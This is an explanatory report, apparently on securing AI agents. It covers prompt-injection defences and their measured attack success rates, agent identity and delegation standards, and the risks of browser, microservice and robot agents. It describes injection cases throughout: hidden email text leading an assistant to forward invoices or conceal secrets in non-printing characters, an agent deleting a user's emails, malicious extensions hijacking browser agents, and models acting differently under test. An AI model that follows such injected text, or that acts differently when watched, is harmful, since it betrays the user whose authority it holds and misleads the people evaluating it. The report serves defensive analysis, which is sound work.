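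The third design keeps planning apart from untrusted text. A planning model receives only the owner's request. It writes a short program that finds the March invoices, has a second model extract the amounts, adds them up and sends the result to the accountant. The scaffold takes the accountant's address from the contact list before any email is opened. The hidden text reaches only the second model, which has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding invoices, so the theft fails even though the second model is completely fooled.

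The bank details get through if the second model drafts the message, because the plan fixes which actions happen but not their contents. They are blocked if that model can return only numbers. The risk is much greater if the owner says, "Reply to this email with the information the sender wants," and the sender is the attacker. The plan then legitimately includes searching the mailbox and sending a message to the attacker's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden text could then make the assistant look up further secrets and conceal them in the reply as non-printing characters.

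The designs also differ in what they can do for an honest user. The workflow does one job, while the free-running agent can handle almost any request, including "do whatever my manager's last email asks". The planner cannot handle that request, because its plan would have to depend on an email it must not read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such requests are rare for an email assistant, so a flexible planner would lose little. That seems right for email, but a program that repairs software has to choose its next step after seeing why the last test failed. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) similarly describes designs in which the planning model receives only sealed variables, which it can pass on but never read, as suited to simple applications.

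### Experiments that change the design and keep the model

The best-known system of the third kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request, a quarantined model handles outside data, and ordinary software tracks which values came from untrusted sources and keeps them away from privileged operations. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser design and compares it with CaMeL. One agent reads everything but cannot act, and another holds the tools but cannot read untrusted text. Before each step, the reading agent may send the acting agent a hint of at most 100 characters (200 in the *AgentDojo* tests), which a detector screens.

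All the figures in the table come from Hu and colleagues. The software repair tests used 232 bugs, with attacks hidden in the bug reports. The 60 customer-management and finance tasks came from DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark of agents in simulated workplaces. "No contact" means the reading agent could not send anything to the acting agent.

| Test and model | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
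|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Single agent | 97.0% | 61.2% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no contact | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single agent | 41.5% | 61.9% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 0.0% | 30.9% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 0.1% | 62.9% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Single agent | 10.0% | 95.0% |
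| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 3.3% | 95.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Single agent | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 3.3% | 93.3% |

With the same model, changing the design reduced attack success from 97% to zero. The comparison with no contact is less informative than it looks, because the acting agent had to fix a bug without learning what the bug was. CaMeL's result is more informative. It stopped every attack but completed half as many tasks as the single agent. Hu and colleagues cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three to save computing costs, but the original paper had reported completing only about 35% of tasks, so the cut explains little of the loss.

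Twin Agent appears to avoid this trade-off, with some qualifications. Its score on the Slack tasks in *AgentDojo* fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, although gains on other tasks offset this in the overall score. It costs roughly twice as much to run as a single agent on software repair. It also lets some attacker-controlled text reach the part that decides, and relies on short messages being too weak to hijack a good model. Hu and colleagues tested this with purpose-built attacks. They could make the reading agent pass on a malicious hint every time, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded. This suggests that the earlier successes were due to chance, but an attacker can make many attempts. Hu and colleagues accept that the design offers no formal guarantee.

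In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) report an experiment closer to the mailbox example. They tried 22,899 attack emails from an earlier public contest on an assistant that used the model gpt-5-mini, and 649 worked. They then split the assistant into a reader, which could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send mail but saw only the summary. Two of the 649 attacks still worked. When the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields, none of them worked. Fixed fields without the split let 92 through, so most of the protection came from taking the sending tool away from the agent that read the mail.

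The reduction from 649 to 2 probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because each had worked once. Models vary from run to run, so some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second try against the original assistant. Cheng and Tsao also did not adapt the attacks to the new design. With the full defence in place, 63.7% of the summaries still contained some of the injected content, so the actor was less well shielded than the figure of zero suggests. They did not measure how well the split assistant did its ordinary work.

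Nguyen and colleagues found that even a change of scaffold affects whether attacks succeed. They took 456 cases in which an attack had worked on an agent whose only tool was the command line, and repeated them in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same model, task and attack. The attack worked again in only 22.4% of cases. This exaggerates the drop, because they repeated only attacks that had succeeded the first time. Some models also performed poorly on their assigned tasks in the new scaffolds. GPT-4o-mini completed 20.5% of its tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack across the main benchmark, and an agent that cannot finish the user's task may also be unable to finish the attacker's.

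The same paper gives a reason not to rely on design alone. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two controls to their command-line agent, one modelled on CaMeL and one on Progent, a system that restricts an agent to the permissions its task requires. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any of five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate was 6.5% without the Progent-based control and 27.1% with it. The Progent-based control also cut completed tasks by roughly two thirds or more on three of the four models for which they measured this.

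The adaptation probably explains much of this. The agent still read untrusted text and chose its own commands, and only a filter checked those commands before they ran. A command line that can do the user's work can usually do the attacker's too. The measure may also contribute. Nguyen and colleagues count an agent as compromised once it starts to pursue the injected goal, even if it does no damage, so a filter that blocks the last command could protect the user without improving the score. They limit their conclusion to their own versions of the two controls. Still, many real agents work at a command line, and a developer who adds such a filter to one should not assume that it has CaMeL's protection.

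### How far better training narrows the gap

Nguyen and colleagues also kept the design of a command-line agent the same and varied the model's training. They compared Meta's ordinary Llama models with Meta SecAlign, a version trained to resist injected instructions. The two filters had not helped on this kind of agent, but with SecAlign, attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger.

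General improvements in models reduce the risk less dependably. In the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, 41.9%, although it is newer than several models that did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. The 19 models tested don't include any of the most recent flagships, which may do better.

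A better design prevents fewer attacks when the model already resists them well. On the 60 DecodingTrust-Agent tasks, 6 attacks succeeded against the single agent with GPT-5.2 and 16 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while 2 succeeded against Twin Agent with either model. The split therefore prevented 4 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 14 with Gemini. But in the software repair test, 97% of the attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded. The hidden instruction was inside the bug report, which the agent had to act on, so little marked it as foreign. The value of a good design seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model.

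Low attack success rates in published tests may also be partly due to old attacks. The assistant that Cheng and Tsao tested resisted 97.2% of the contest emails with no added defence, about the same rate as GPT-4o mini had reached with five combined defences. However, the contestants had written those emails to beat GPT-4o mini and another older model. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of whether defences remain usable in open-ended tasks, says that its own attacks are rather weak against the latest models because research on attacks has fallen behind research on defences.

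Even if the 97.2% held up, it would be poor protection for a mailbox anyone can write to. If each attack email has an independent 2.8% chance of success, an attacker who sends 25 has a slightly better than even chance that at least one succeeds. An agent that cannot send mail cannot forward the invoices, no matter how many emails the attacker sends.

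## Identity: whose authority an agent uses

An agent with an email tool can send only what the mail server accepts under the agent's credential. That credential also determines whose name appears on the message and what else the agent can open. Two assistants with the same model, scaffold and tools can therefore carry very different risks if one has access to one mailbox for a day and the other has its owner's password for every work system.

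### Four things called "agent identity"

Suppose Maria, who works in a company's accounts department, uses the mailbox assistant. The assistant may have an identifier, a name such as "invoice-assistant" that distinguishes it from other software. It may also have a credential, typically a cryptographic key, that it uses to prove the name is its own. When it searches Maria's mail, it uses the authority of a principal, in this case Maria. The company may also keep a record of who built the assistant, who runs it, and which model and instructions it contains. People call each of these the agent's identity, but a company can easily have one without the others.

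Any program can announce a name, so a name without a credential does not prove an agent's identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires every agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that cryptographically binds the agent to it. The proposal rejects static API keys, the fixed passwords that programs often use to call a service, because anyone with a copy can use the key and it does not show who is using it.

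The *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for login technology, distinguishes the software, the particular running copy, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential, and the subject on whose behalf the agent acts. Context should be listed separately because two copies of the same program may behave quite differently if they have different standing instructions. The Foundation finds no way to record that difference in existing identity frameworks. DePriest, Wang and Malnick also treat agent identity as several problems in *NIST and AI agents* (2026).

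A company that says all its agents have identities may thus mean only that it keeps a list of their names. To judge what a hijacked agent could do, an analyst mostly needs to know the principal and the permissions that come with the credential.

### Four ways an agent can reach a service

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use its user's login. The OpenID Foundation calls this the most pressing threat to agent systems. Its members report that assistants at private equity firms read email and documents under a partner's login, and that agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a customer disputes a refusal, the log shows the adjuster's name whether the adjuster or the agent refused the claim. These reports are about unnamed firms, so they don't show how common the practice is, but Fisher, drawing on the comments to NIST, also describes credential sharing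 as common.

Under recorded delegation, the agent uses its own credential and proof that the user gave it part of their authority. The log records both the agent and the user. Maria can withdraw the assistant's access and keep using her own account.

An agent may also act only under its own workload identity, a credential issued to running software. This suits a program that scans a company's servers every night, because no particular person requests each scan. It suits a shared assistant less well, because the log records the assistant but not the employee who gave it the job. The log may not even show which copy of the assistant acted. The architecture draft in Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly in several instances.

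Finally, the service may be unable to identify the agent. A shopping agent can visit a website as an anonymous customer, and ten agents can share one API key. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that websites need to distinguish people, agents that people have authorized, and malicious bots. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which summarized the coalition's comments, existing bot detectors mainly block automation and were not designed to recognise legitimate agents.

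| Arrangement | Whom the log names | What someone can revoke | What a hijacked agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The user | The user's login, which also locks out the user | Everything the user can reach |
| Recorded delegation | The agent and the user | This agent's grant from this user | What the user delegated |
| Own workload identity | The agent | The agent's credential, for everyone it serves | All the agent's own permissions |
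| Unidentified to the service | Nobody, or the owner of a shared key | The shared key, for every program that uses it | Whatever the key opens, or whatever any visitor can do |

One agent often uses several of these arrangements at once. Maria's assistant might read her mail under recorded delegation and call the language model with a shared API key. The OpenID Foundation complained in March that most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required such keys for direct access. This may be changing, because the minutes of a June IETF meeting (2026) link to an OpenAI developer guide on workload identity. The table therefore classifies an agent's connections, and an analyst has to fill in a row for each one.

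Naming an agent makes it easier to trace, but the name doesn't show whether someone has hijacked it. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on the joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. In those cases, the log correctly identifies the agent but not the outsider whose text it followed.

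### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. In the classic example, a shared compiler has permission to write files in its own directory, which also contains the billing records. A user who doesn't have permission to change those records asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites it. The program responsible is known and had permission to write there, but the user who chose the file did not.

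A shared agent can make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant for all staff has its own workload identity and can read every salary. An employee asks what a colleague earns. If the salary database receives only the assistant's identity, it returns the figure. If the request also carries the employee's identity, the database can check whether that employee may see the figure. For this reason, Kasselman and colleagues require services to consider the user's identity whenever an agent acts on a user's behalf.

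Checking the principal helps much less against indirect prompt injection. When Maria's assistant forwards her invoices to a stranger, the request carries Maria's identity, and Maria is allowed to read and send those invoices. The stranger never enters the chain of identities because he is only the author of a message in the mail system. Delegation still helps somewhat, since it keeps the stranger from reaching anything Maria did not delegate.

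The OpenID Foundation also uses "confused deputy" for cases where agents call one another until their identities become unclear, which lets an attacker who controls one agent pose as another. This is closer to impersonation. Stronger credentials at each step can prevent it, but they would not have protected the billing file.

### How delegation works, step by step

Two existing technologies provide most of what recorded delegation needs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives running software a name and a credential. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Many people know it from the screens where they approve an app's access to their calendar. The steps below show how Maria's assistant would follow the pattern that Kasselman and colleagues recommend.

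1. The assistant starts on a company server. A SPIFFE service checks which program is running and where, and if the answers satisfy the company's policy, issues a short-lived credential. The credential ties a cryptographic key to the assistant's name. The scaffold keeps the key away from the model, so injected text cannot persuade the model to reveal it.

2. The assistant sends Maria's browser to an authorization server, which decides what access to grant. Maria logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves limited access to her mail. The server sends the assistant a code through the browser. The assistant never sees her password.

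3. The assistant presents the code and proves its own identity with the SPIFFE credential. In return it receives an access token, a signed digital pass. The field "client_id" names the assistant and the field "sub" names Maria. Other fields state which service the token is for, what it permits and when it expires.

4. The assistant calls the mail tool with this token. To find old invoices, the tool has to query a separate archive. It should not pass the assistant's token along, because anyone who stole the token from the archive's logs could then use it against the mail tool.

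5. The tool therefore asks the authorization server for a token exchange. It submits the token it received and names the archive as the service it wants to reach. It may add a second token that identifies the party doing the acting. The server checks its policy and issues a new token that works only at the archive.

RFC 8693, the standard for the last step, allows two different results. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only Maria, so the archive's log looks the same as if someone had borrowed her login. Under delegation, the token identifies Maria as the subject and records the acting party in a separate "act" field. Even if a vendor says its product supports token exchange, a buyer has to ask what the tokens contain to find out whether the agent will appear in the logs.

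The OpenID Foundation describes a longer chain, in which a request passes from a person through three agents and the final service may see only the last agent. RFC 8693 lets a server record earlier actors by nesting one "act" field inside another, but nothing requires every server along the way to do so. The standard also treats earlier actors as information only, so the archive may log that a distrusted agent handled the request earlier, but it must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields.

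An exchange also doesn't necessarily reduce what a token permits. Kasselman and colleagues and the OpenID Foundation want permissions to narrow after each exchange, but an administrator has to write that policy. A newer design called transaction tokens ties each token to the details of one transaction, so a thief who steals a token for a payment of 50 euros cannot use it to pay 5,000. The Foundation notes that few systems have implemented this design yet.

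If Maria approves a request by clicking "allow" in the assistant's own window, the only evidence of her approval comes from the assistant. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server to obtain her consent through a separate channel, such as a notification on her phone. They admit that the existing protocol for this works poorly when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

The first step also depends on where the agent runs, so an assistant with a sound identity at work might have practically none at home. A company's server platform can confirm which program it started, but a home laptop may have nothing that does this. The IETF minutes describe issuing agent credentials as very dependent on infrastructure. Fisher warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and inherit broad access.

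### Forty permissions, twelve and three

An invented example shows how much the choice of arrangement can matter. Maria has 40 permissions across the company's systems. The administrator has given the assistant a role with 12 of them, those useful for office work. Her task, emailing the total of the March invoices to the accountant, needs three: searching, reading and sending mail.

If the assistant borrows Maria's login, an attacker who hijacks it can use all 40. Suppose instead that the authorization server grants only permissions that belong to all three sets:

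reach = Maria's permissions ∩ the assistant's role ∩ the task's needs

The symbol ∩ means "the members both sets share". Here the sets share three permissions, so the attacker can't use the other 37. If Maria weren't allowed to send mail outside the company, the sets would share only two and the task would stop, as it should, because otherwise she could use the assistant to get around the rule.

Suppose the assistant now hands the search to a sub-agent whose role has six permissions. The sub-agent's share of the task needs only two of them, searching and reading mail. The other four give access to file stores that the assistant's role does not cover.

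| How the agents get their authority | Assistant | Sub-agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's login, passed on | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Each agent's full role | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Assistant limited to the task, sub-agent using its full role | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Every set intersected at each step | 3 | 2 | 3 |

An administrator can easily create the setup in the third row by accident. The administrator has limited the assistant carefully, but an attacker who controls it can ask the sub-agent to open the four file stores, which makes the sub-agent a confused deputy. The OpenID Foundation calls the general problem privilege accumulation. Its remedy is the setup in the fourth row, where no agent receives broader authority than whoever delegated to it.

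Counting permissions can also make the result look better than it is. Stealing the invoices requires permission to search, read and send, and those are the three permissions that remain. The intersection therefore protects the payroll and the customer database but not the invoices. To protect the invoices, the third permission would have to be "send mail to the accountant" rather than "send mail", and the theft would then fail even if the model obeyed the stranger. Fisher points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that allows grants this detailed.

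The formula also assumes a single user. The Foundation asks whose permissions apply when an agent serves a chat channel with twelve members. If the agent uses only the permissions all twelve share, one new intern can make it nearly useless to the other eleven. If it uses every permission any member has, the intern can read the director's files by asking the agent. The Foundation says that current frameworks have no way to represent this choice. Booth and colleagues raise the related difficulty of judging the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. Maria may be entitled to see each of 200 invoices but not a list of what every customer pays.

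### What the NCCoE asked, and the answers

In their concept paper for the NCCoE, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. They also asked which data are essential, and whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. SpruceID, which builds digital credential software, answers all of these questions directly in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). The OpenID Foundation and the two industry coalitions were replying to CAISI's earlier request, but much of what they wrote is relevant to the same questions.

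SpruceID recommends giving an agent a long-lived identity with short-lived permissions. Kasselman and colleagues propose nearly the same division, with an identifier that stays stable for the lifetime of the workload identity and credentials that expire quickly. This seems right. If each of an agent's thousand runs gets an unrelated name, nobody can see that the same agent misbehaved on Monday and again on Thursday. Using one name for all the runs fixes that, but doesn't show which run deleted a file. Giving the agent a permanent name and each run a temporary number would solve both problems.

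The Foundation recommends that tokens last only minutes for most operations, but its members have seen four-month tokens stored in vaults for agents to use. Kasselman and colleagues regard quick expiry as an alternative to explicit revocation, although they also require services to reject a token once they learn it has been revoked. The Foundation wants instant revocation as well as quick expiry, with good reason, since an agent that makes 6,000 calls an hour can make 500 in the last five minutes of a token's life. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) groups Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the respondents that asked CAISI for verifiable credentials, scoped authorization and revocation at machine speed.

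SpruceID lists the essential data as the owning organisation, the hardware and software the agent runs on, its authorized capabilities, and a chain of delegation that ends with a legally responsible person or organisation. Because SpruceID wants the capabilities to change with each task, they probably belong in the token rather than in a long-lived identity. The Foundation would add the agent's behavioural configuration, but this raises the question of whether an agent keeps its identity after an update, which the Foundation leaves unresolved. Every extra item also reduces privacy, and Kasselman and colleagues advise keeping personal and sensitive information in tokens to a minimum.

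The respondents differ most about what to tie an identity to. SpruceID wants it tied to all three of hardware, software and organisation, so that each action is attributable and an organisation can be held accountable. The Foundation wants agents registered inside an organisation's trust boundary, with their secrets in protected hardware where available. Kasselman and colleagues also favour protected hardware but do not require it. Tying an identity strictly to one machine might suit a robot, but a cloud platform may move a service to another server several times a day, and the service would then lose its identity or need an exception.

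The Better Identity Coalition wants a verifiable link between an agent and the human who authorized it for a specific task, without exposing that human's own login. This is sensible for online shopping, the coalition's concern, where the agent may not belong to any organization, but it would make little sense for the nightly server scan. Fisher reports that the FIDO standards body is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials that can be bound to users' identities. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked NIST to build on its existing standards. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it also argued that nobody can manage an agent's risk without understanding its permissions, its connections and the paths along which it could move. Critics of the term "AI agent" make a similar argument.

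The technical standards are unfinished. By 9 September the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from being a standard. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate draft from Huawei, also aims to give agents independent identities. Its expiry date was 1 September. The minutes of the group's June meeting describe the existing OAuth specifications as a "maze", with some finished and others still in development.

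SpruceID doubts that OAuth is the right basis. It argues that requiring a new OAuth connection with a human in the loop for each interaction creates needless friction. It prefers signed permissions that an agent carries in a digital wallet and can show to any service. It also suggests that the NCCoE test the two approaches side by side, which would be useful, especially because SpruceID sells credential software and several people who wrote the OAuth-based proposal work for companies that sell identity services, including Okta and Ping Identity.

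### Whether authority should attach to the task

Maria's assistant had a valid name, a sound credential and a properly recorded principal, and it still sent her invoices to a thief. One might object that identity establishes who acts, but what matters is whether the act is safe, and that authority should therefore attach to the task.

Several commenters on Fisher's post made versions of this argument. One wrote that even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid, nobody may be able to tell whether the agent is still doing what its user intended. Another, David Forbes, titled his response "Identity Is Not Authority". The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) instead proposes that an agent should need a certificate of safe behaviour before it may act in sensitive settings. None of these arguments is backed by experiments, and some of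 the commenters have products or papers to promote, but the invoice example shows that the central point is correct.

Some permissions can be assigned and withdrawn without knowing who holds them, so the usual claim that this requires identity is too strong. A theatre assigns the right to a seat without knowing who will sit in it, and it can cancel a ticket by its number. Similarly, a digital ticket could permit an agent to send one message to the accountant before noon, and the mail server would not need the agent's name.

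But the theatre's method works because a stolen ticket deprives someone of only one evening out. If a thief copies an agent's ticket, the mail server can't distinguish the thief from the agent unless the ticket is tied to a key that only the agent holds, and such a key is already a form of identity. The administrator also needs to know which tickets to cancel when an agent misbehaves. If 500 anonymous tickets are in circulation, the only safe course may be to cancel them all. A safety certificate also depends on identity, since it has to apply to a particular agent in a particular configuration. Otherwise a vendor could certify a cautious agent and install another. So only a weaker version of the reply holds. Permissions can exist without identity, but without it they are hard to protect from theft or withdraw selectively.

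The two positions are therefore compatible, and the best token for Maria's task would name her, the assistant, the accountant's address and a time limit. Working out what a task requires is harder. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect someone to translate it into permissions during a planning step, but their proposal doesn't cover how. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. If a model translates the task into permissions after reading a stranger's email, the stranger may be able to influence the permissions too. A planner that sees only Maria's request avoids this risk.

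An agent repairing software decides its next step based on what it finds, so it needs either broad permissions from the start or a way to request more as it works. SpruceID proposes that each request should make sense to a reviewer who knows nothing else about the job. The reviewer could be a person or another agent that a person has authorized. This makes each request easier to judge, but it doesn't help much when a reviewer has to judge a great many. For that reason, the OpenID Foundation would rather have people set policies in advance and review only the few actions that need individual approval.

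## A browser extension, a microservice and a robot compared

Browser extensions, microservices and robots can each be built with many different architectures, so this section compares one specific system of each kind. The extension, introduced in the comparison of definitions, uses a model to read pages and click for its user. The microservice investigates failed payments. Another program sends it a payment number, and a model decides which internal systems to query and whether to retry or refund the payment. The robot moves boxes in a warehouse, and a language model chooses where it goes and what it lifts, based on what its camera records.

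| | Browser extension | Payment microservice | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Everything the user can see or do on sites where they are logged in | Payment records, money, and the programs that rely on the service's answers | People nearby, goods and the building |
| Who can feed it hostile input | The author of any page, advert or email it opens, and other installed extensions | The programs that call it, and anyone whose text ends up in a record it reads | Anyone who can put a sign or object in front of the camera, and anyone who can give it orders |
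| Whose authority it uses | The user's, through live logins | Its own, through a machine credential | The operator's for its orders, but the motors check nobody's |
| What it can change | Messages, purchases, files and settings on those sites | Whatever its credential permits, such as issuing a refund | Its own position and that of anything it can push or lift |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Sometimes: a deleted email may be in the trash, but a sent one is gone | Usually, if someone notices before the money leaves the bank | Not if it has injured someone |
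| Which discipline already covers it | Browser security | Cloud and application security | Machine safety and industrial control security |

### The extension: strangers' pages and the user's logins

Browser makers have long treated every page as hostile. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) lists three resulting rules: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write to the address bar. Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which since 1995 has stopped one website from reading another's data.

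An agent can get around a browser's same-origin policy. The policy stops a script on a recipe site from reading the user's bank page in the next tab, but the agent can read both pages because the user can. A hidden instruction on the recipe site could therefore have the agent copy the bank balance into a form there. University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection could make the agent read across sites even though the policy still stopped scripts from doing so, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

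Hostile input can also come from inside the browser. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension. The attacker must first get the user to install the malicious extension, which isn't necessary when attacking through a web page.

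Claude in Chrome borrows its user's logins. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that the extension reads pages, types, clicks and fills in forms "using your existing logins". The company presents this as an advantage, because the extension can then reach internal dashboards and vendor portals that don't otherwise connect to Claude. The same access can also lead to mundane damage. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an early test in which an email claimed that messages needed deleting for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking.

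### Published injection rates for browser agents

Anthropic has published injection rates for its browser agent since August 2025. VentureBeat notes that other developers do not break their rates down by the kind of environment the agent works in, so most of the evidence here comes from one company's tests of its own product. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were measured with the model set to reason in writing before it acts. Red-teamers are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

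| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.7% | 0% |
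| 2026, at general release | Opus 4.5 again | Red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7%, using the safeguards of November 2025 |

When the first figures came out, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic had run the test in an autonomous mode that it did not recommend. By default, the extension asked users before taking risky actions, and users could also withdraw its access to particular sites.

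The table does not show a steady trend, because Anthropic replaced its tests as its models began to pass them. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. The same model, with the strongest safeguards of that month, failed 16.7% of the time against the red-teamers' stronger attacks. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading method, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a buyer in November who read 1.4% as a property of the product would have been misled.

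The recent improvement comes partly from training and partly from two controls outside the model. Detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, scan what the agent reads, and a classifier compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. In its July report on Opus 5, Anthropic found that attacks on another model, Mythos 5, succeeded 29.7% of the time without these controls and never succeeded with both.

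The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Opus 5's attack success rate of zero with OpenAI's admission the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. The result is impressive, but it covers only 1,290 attempts. If the true rate were 0.2% and the attempts were independent, a test of that size would produce no successes about one time in 13. At that rate, an attacker who hid an instruction on a page that 100,000 agents read would succeed about 200 times. Anthropic reports a 0.3% success rate for Fable 5 with the same controls, and rates all of those successes as low in severity.

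Anthropic cautioned in May that the test might also miss weaknesses specific to later models, because the red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an attempt to prevent this for Chrome's own agent by using a hidden proxy to supply imitation sites at what look like real web addresses.

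Anthropic's results for other kinds of work are relevant to whether one analysis can cover all agents. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts when it wrote code, 0.82% when it operated a desktop and 29.7% when it used a browser. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 0.31%, 2.25% and 0.93%. Someone who chose between the two models on the desktop results would have picked Mythos 5, but in a browser without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. The three tests used different attackers and different numbers of scenarios, so the browser may not account for all of the difference between settings. These differences in test design also make a score from one setting a poor guide to another, even when both settings are on the same computer.

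The July report compares models from different developers in only one test, which covers coding, computer use and tool use and was built with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This isn't a browser test, so the results are weak evidence of how those companies' browser agents would fare.

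### How an agentic service differs from a microservice

The payment service looks like any other microservice from outside. It runs on the same cloud platform as the others, receives requests over the same network and presents the same kind of credential. Booth and colleagues asked how agentic architectures differ from microservices, and on credentials the difference was small. Five of the six standards they consider for their project are general identity and access standards. The sixth, the Model Context Protocol, connects models to tools and is specific to AI.

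The main difference is between a workflow and an agent. A conventional payment checker might always query the ledger, then the bank's reply, then a fraud list, so it has one path to test. A model with five tools and up to six steps can make 19,530 different sequences of calls. Most would be pointless, but a reviewer can't rule them out by reading the code.

The conventional checker needs three read permissions, which anyone can confirm from its code. The agentic version needs permission for every tool the model might reasonably choose, so it can issue refunds even during the many runs that only require a lookup. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), a Washington think tank's filing to NIST, argues that federal security frameworks assume software that executes predefined instructions "and nothing more". It recommends that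 government buyers require "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. If a fixed sequence of three queries solves most failed payments, the company should use that sequence and call the agent only for the rest.

Replies from other services also carry a different risk. Bad data from a compromised neighbour may cause an ordinary microservice to compute a wrong answer, but an agentic service puts the reply into its model's input, where text can redirect its next action. Anthropic points out in its filing to NIST that a compromised tool therefore creates both a code-execution risk and a prompt-injection risk. The danger is greatest for tools that someone else hosts, because the host can change a tool's behaviour after the customer has approved it. Siskind and colleagues cite a February count by the security firm Koi, which found 824 malicious add-ons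 among about 10,700 in one open marketplace for agents.

Agents also need different monitoring. Operators of microservices look for stolen credentials, unauthorized access and odd network traffic. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss this, because no attacker is involved and every request is valid. Anthropic based its list of threats on its own research and testing rather than on observed incidents, so it is unclear how often such threats occur in practice.

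A firm can therefore keep its existing credentials, network rules and deployment process for agentic services. It also has to limit which tools the model may call and what details it may pass to them. It has to treat replies from its own services as untrusted input if an outsider could have written any part of them, as when the firm's database returns a payment reference that a customer typed.

### A theft that needed no model

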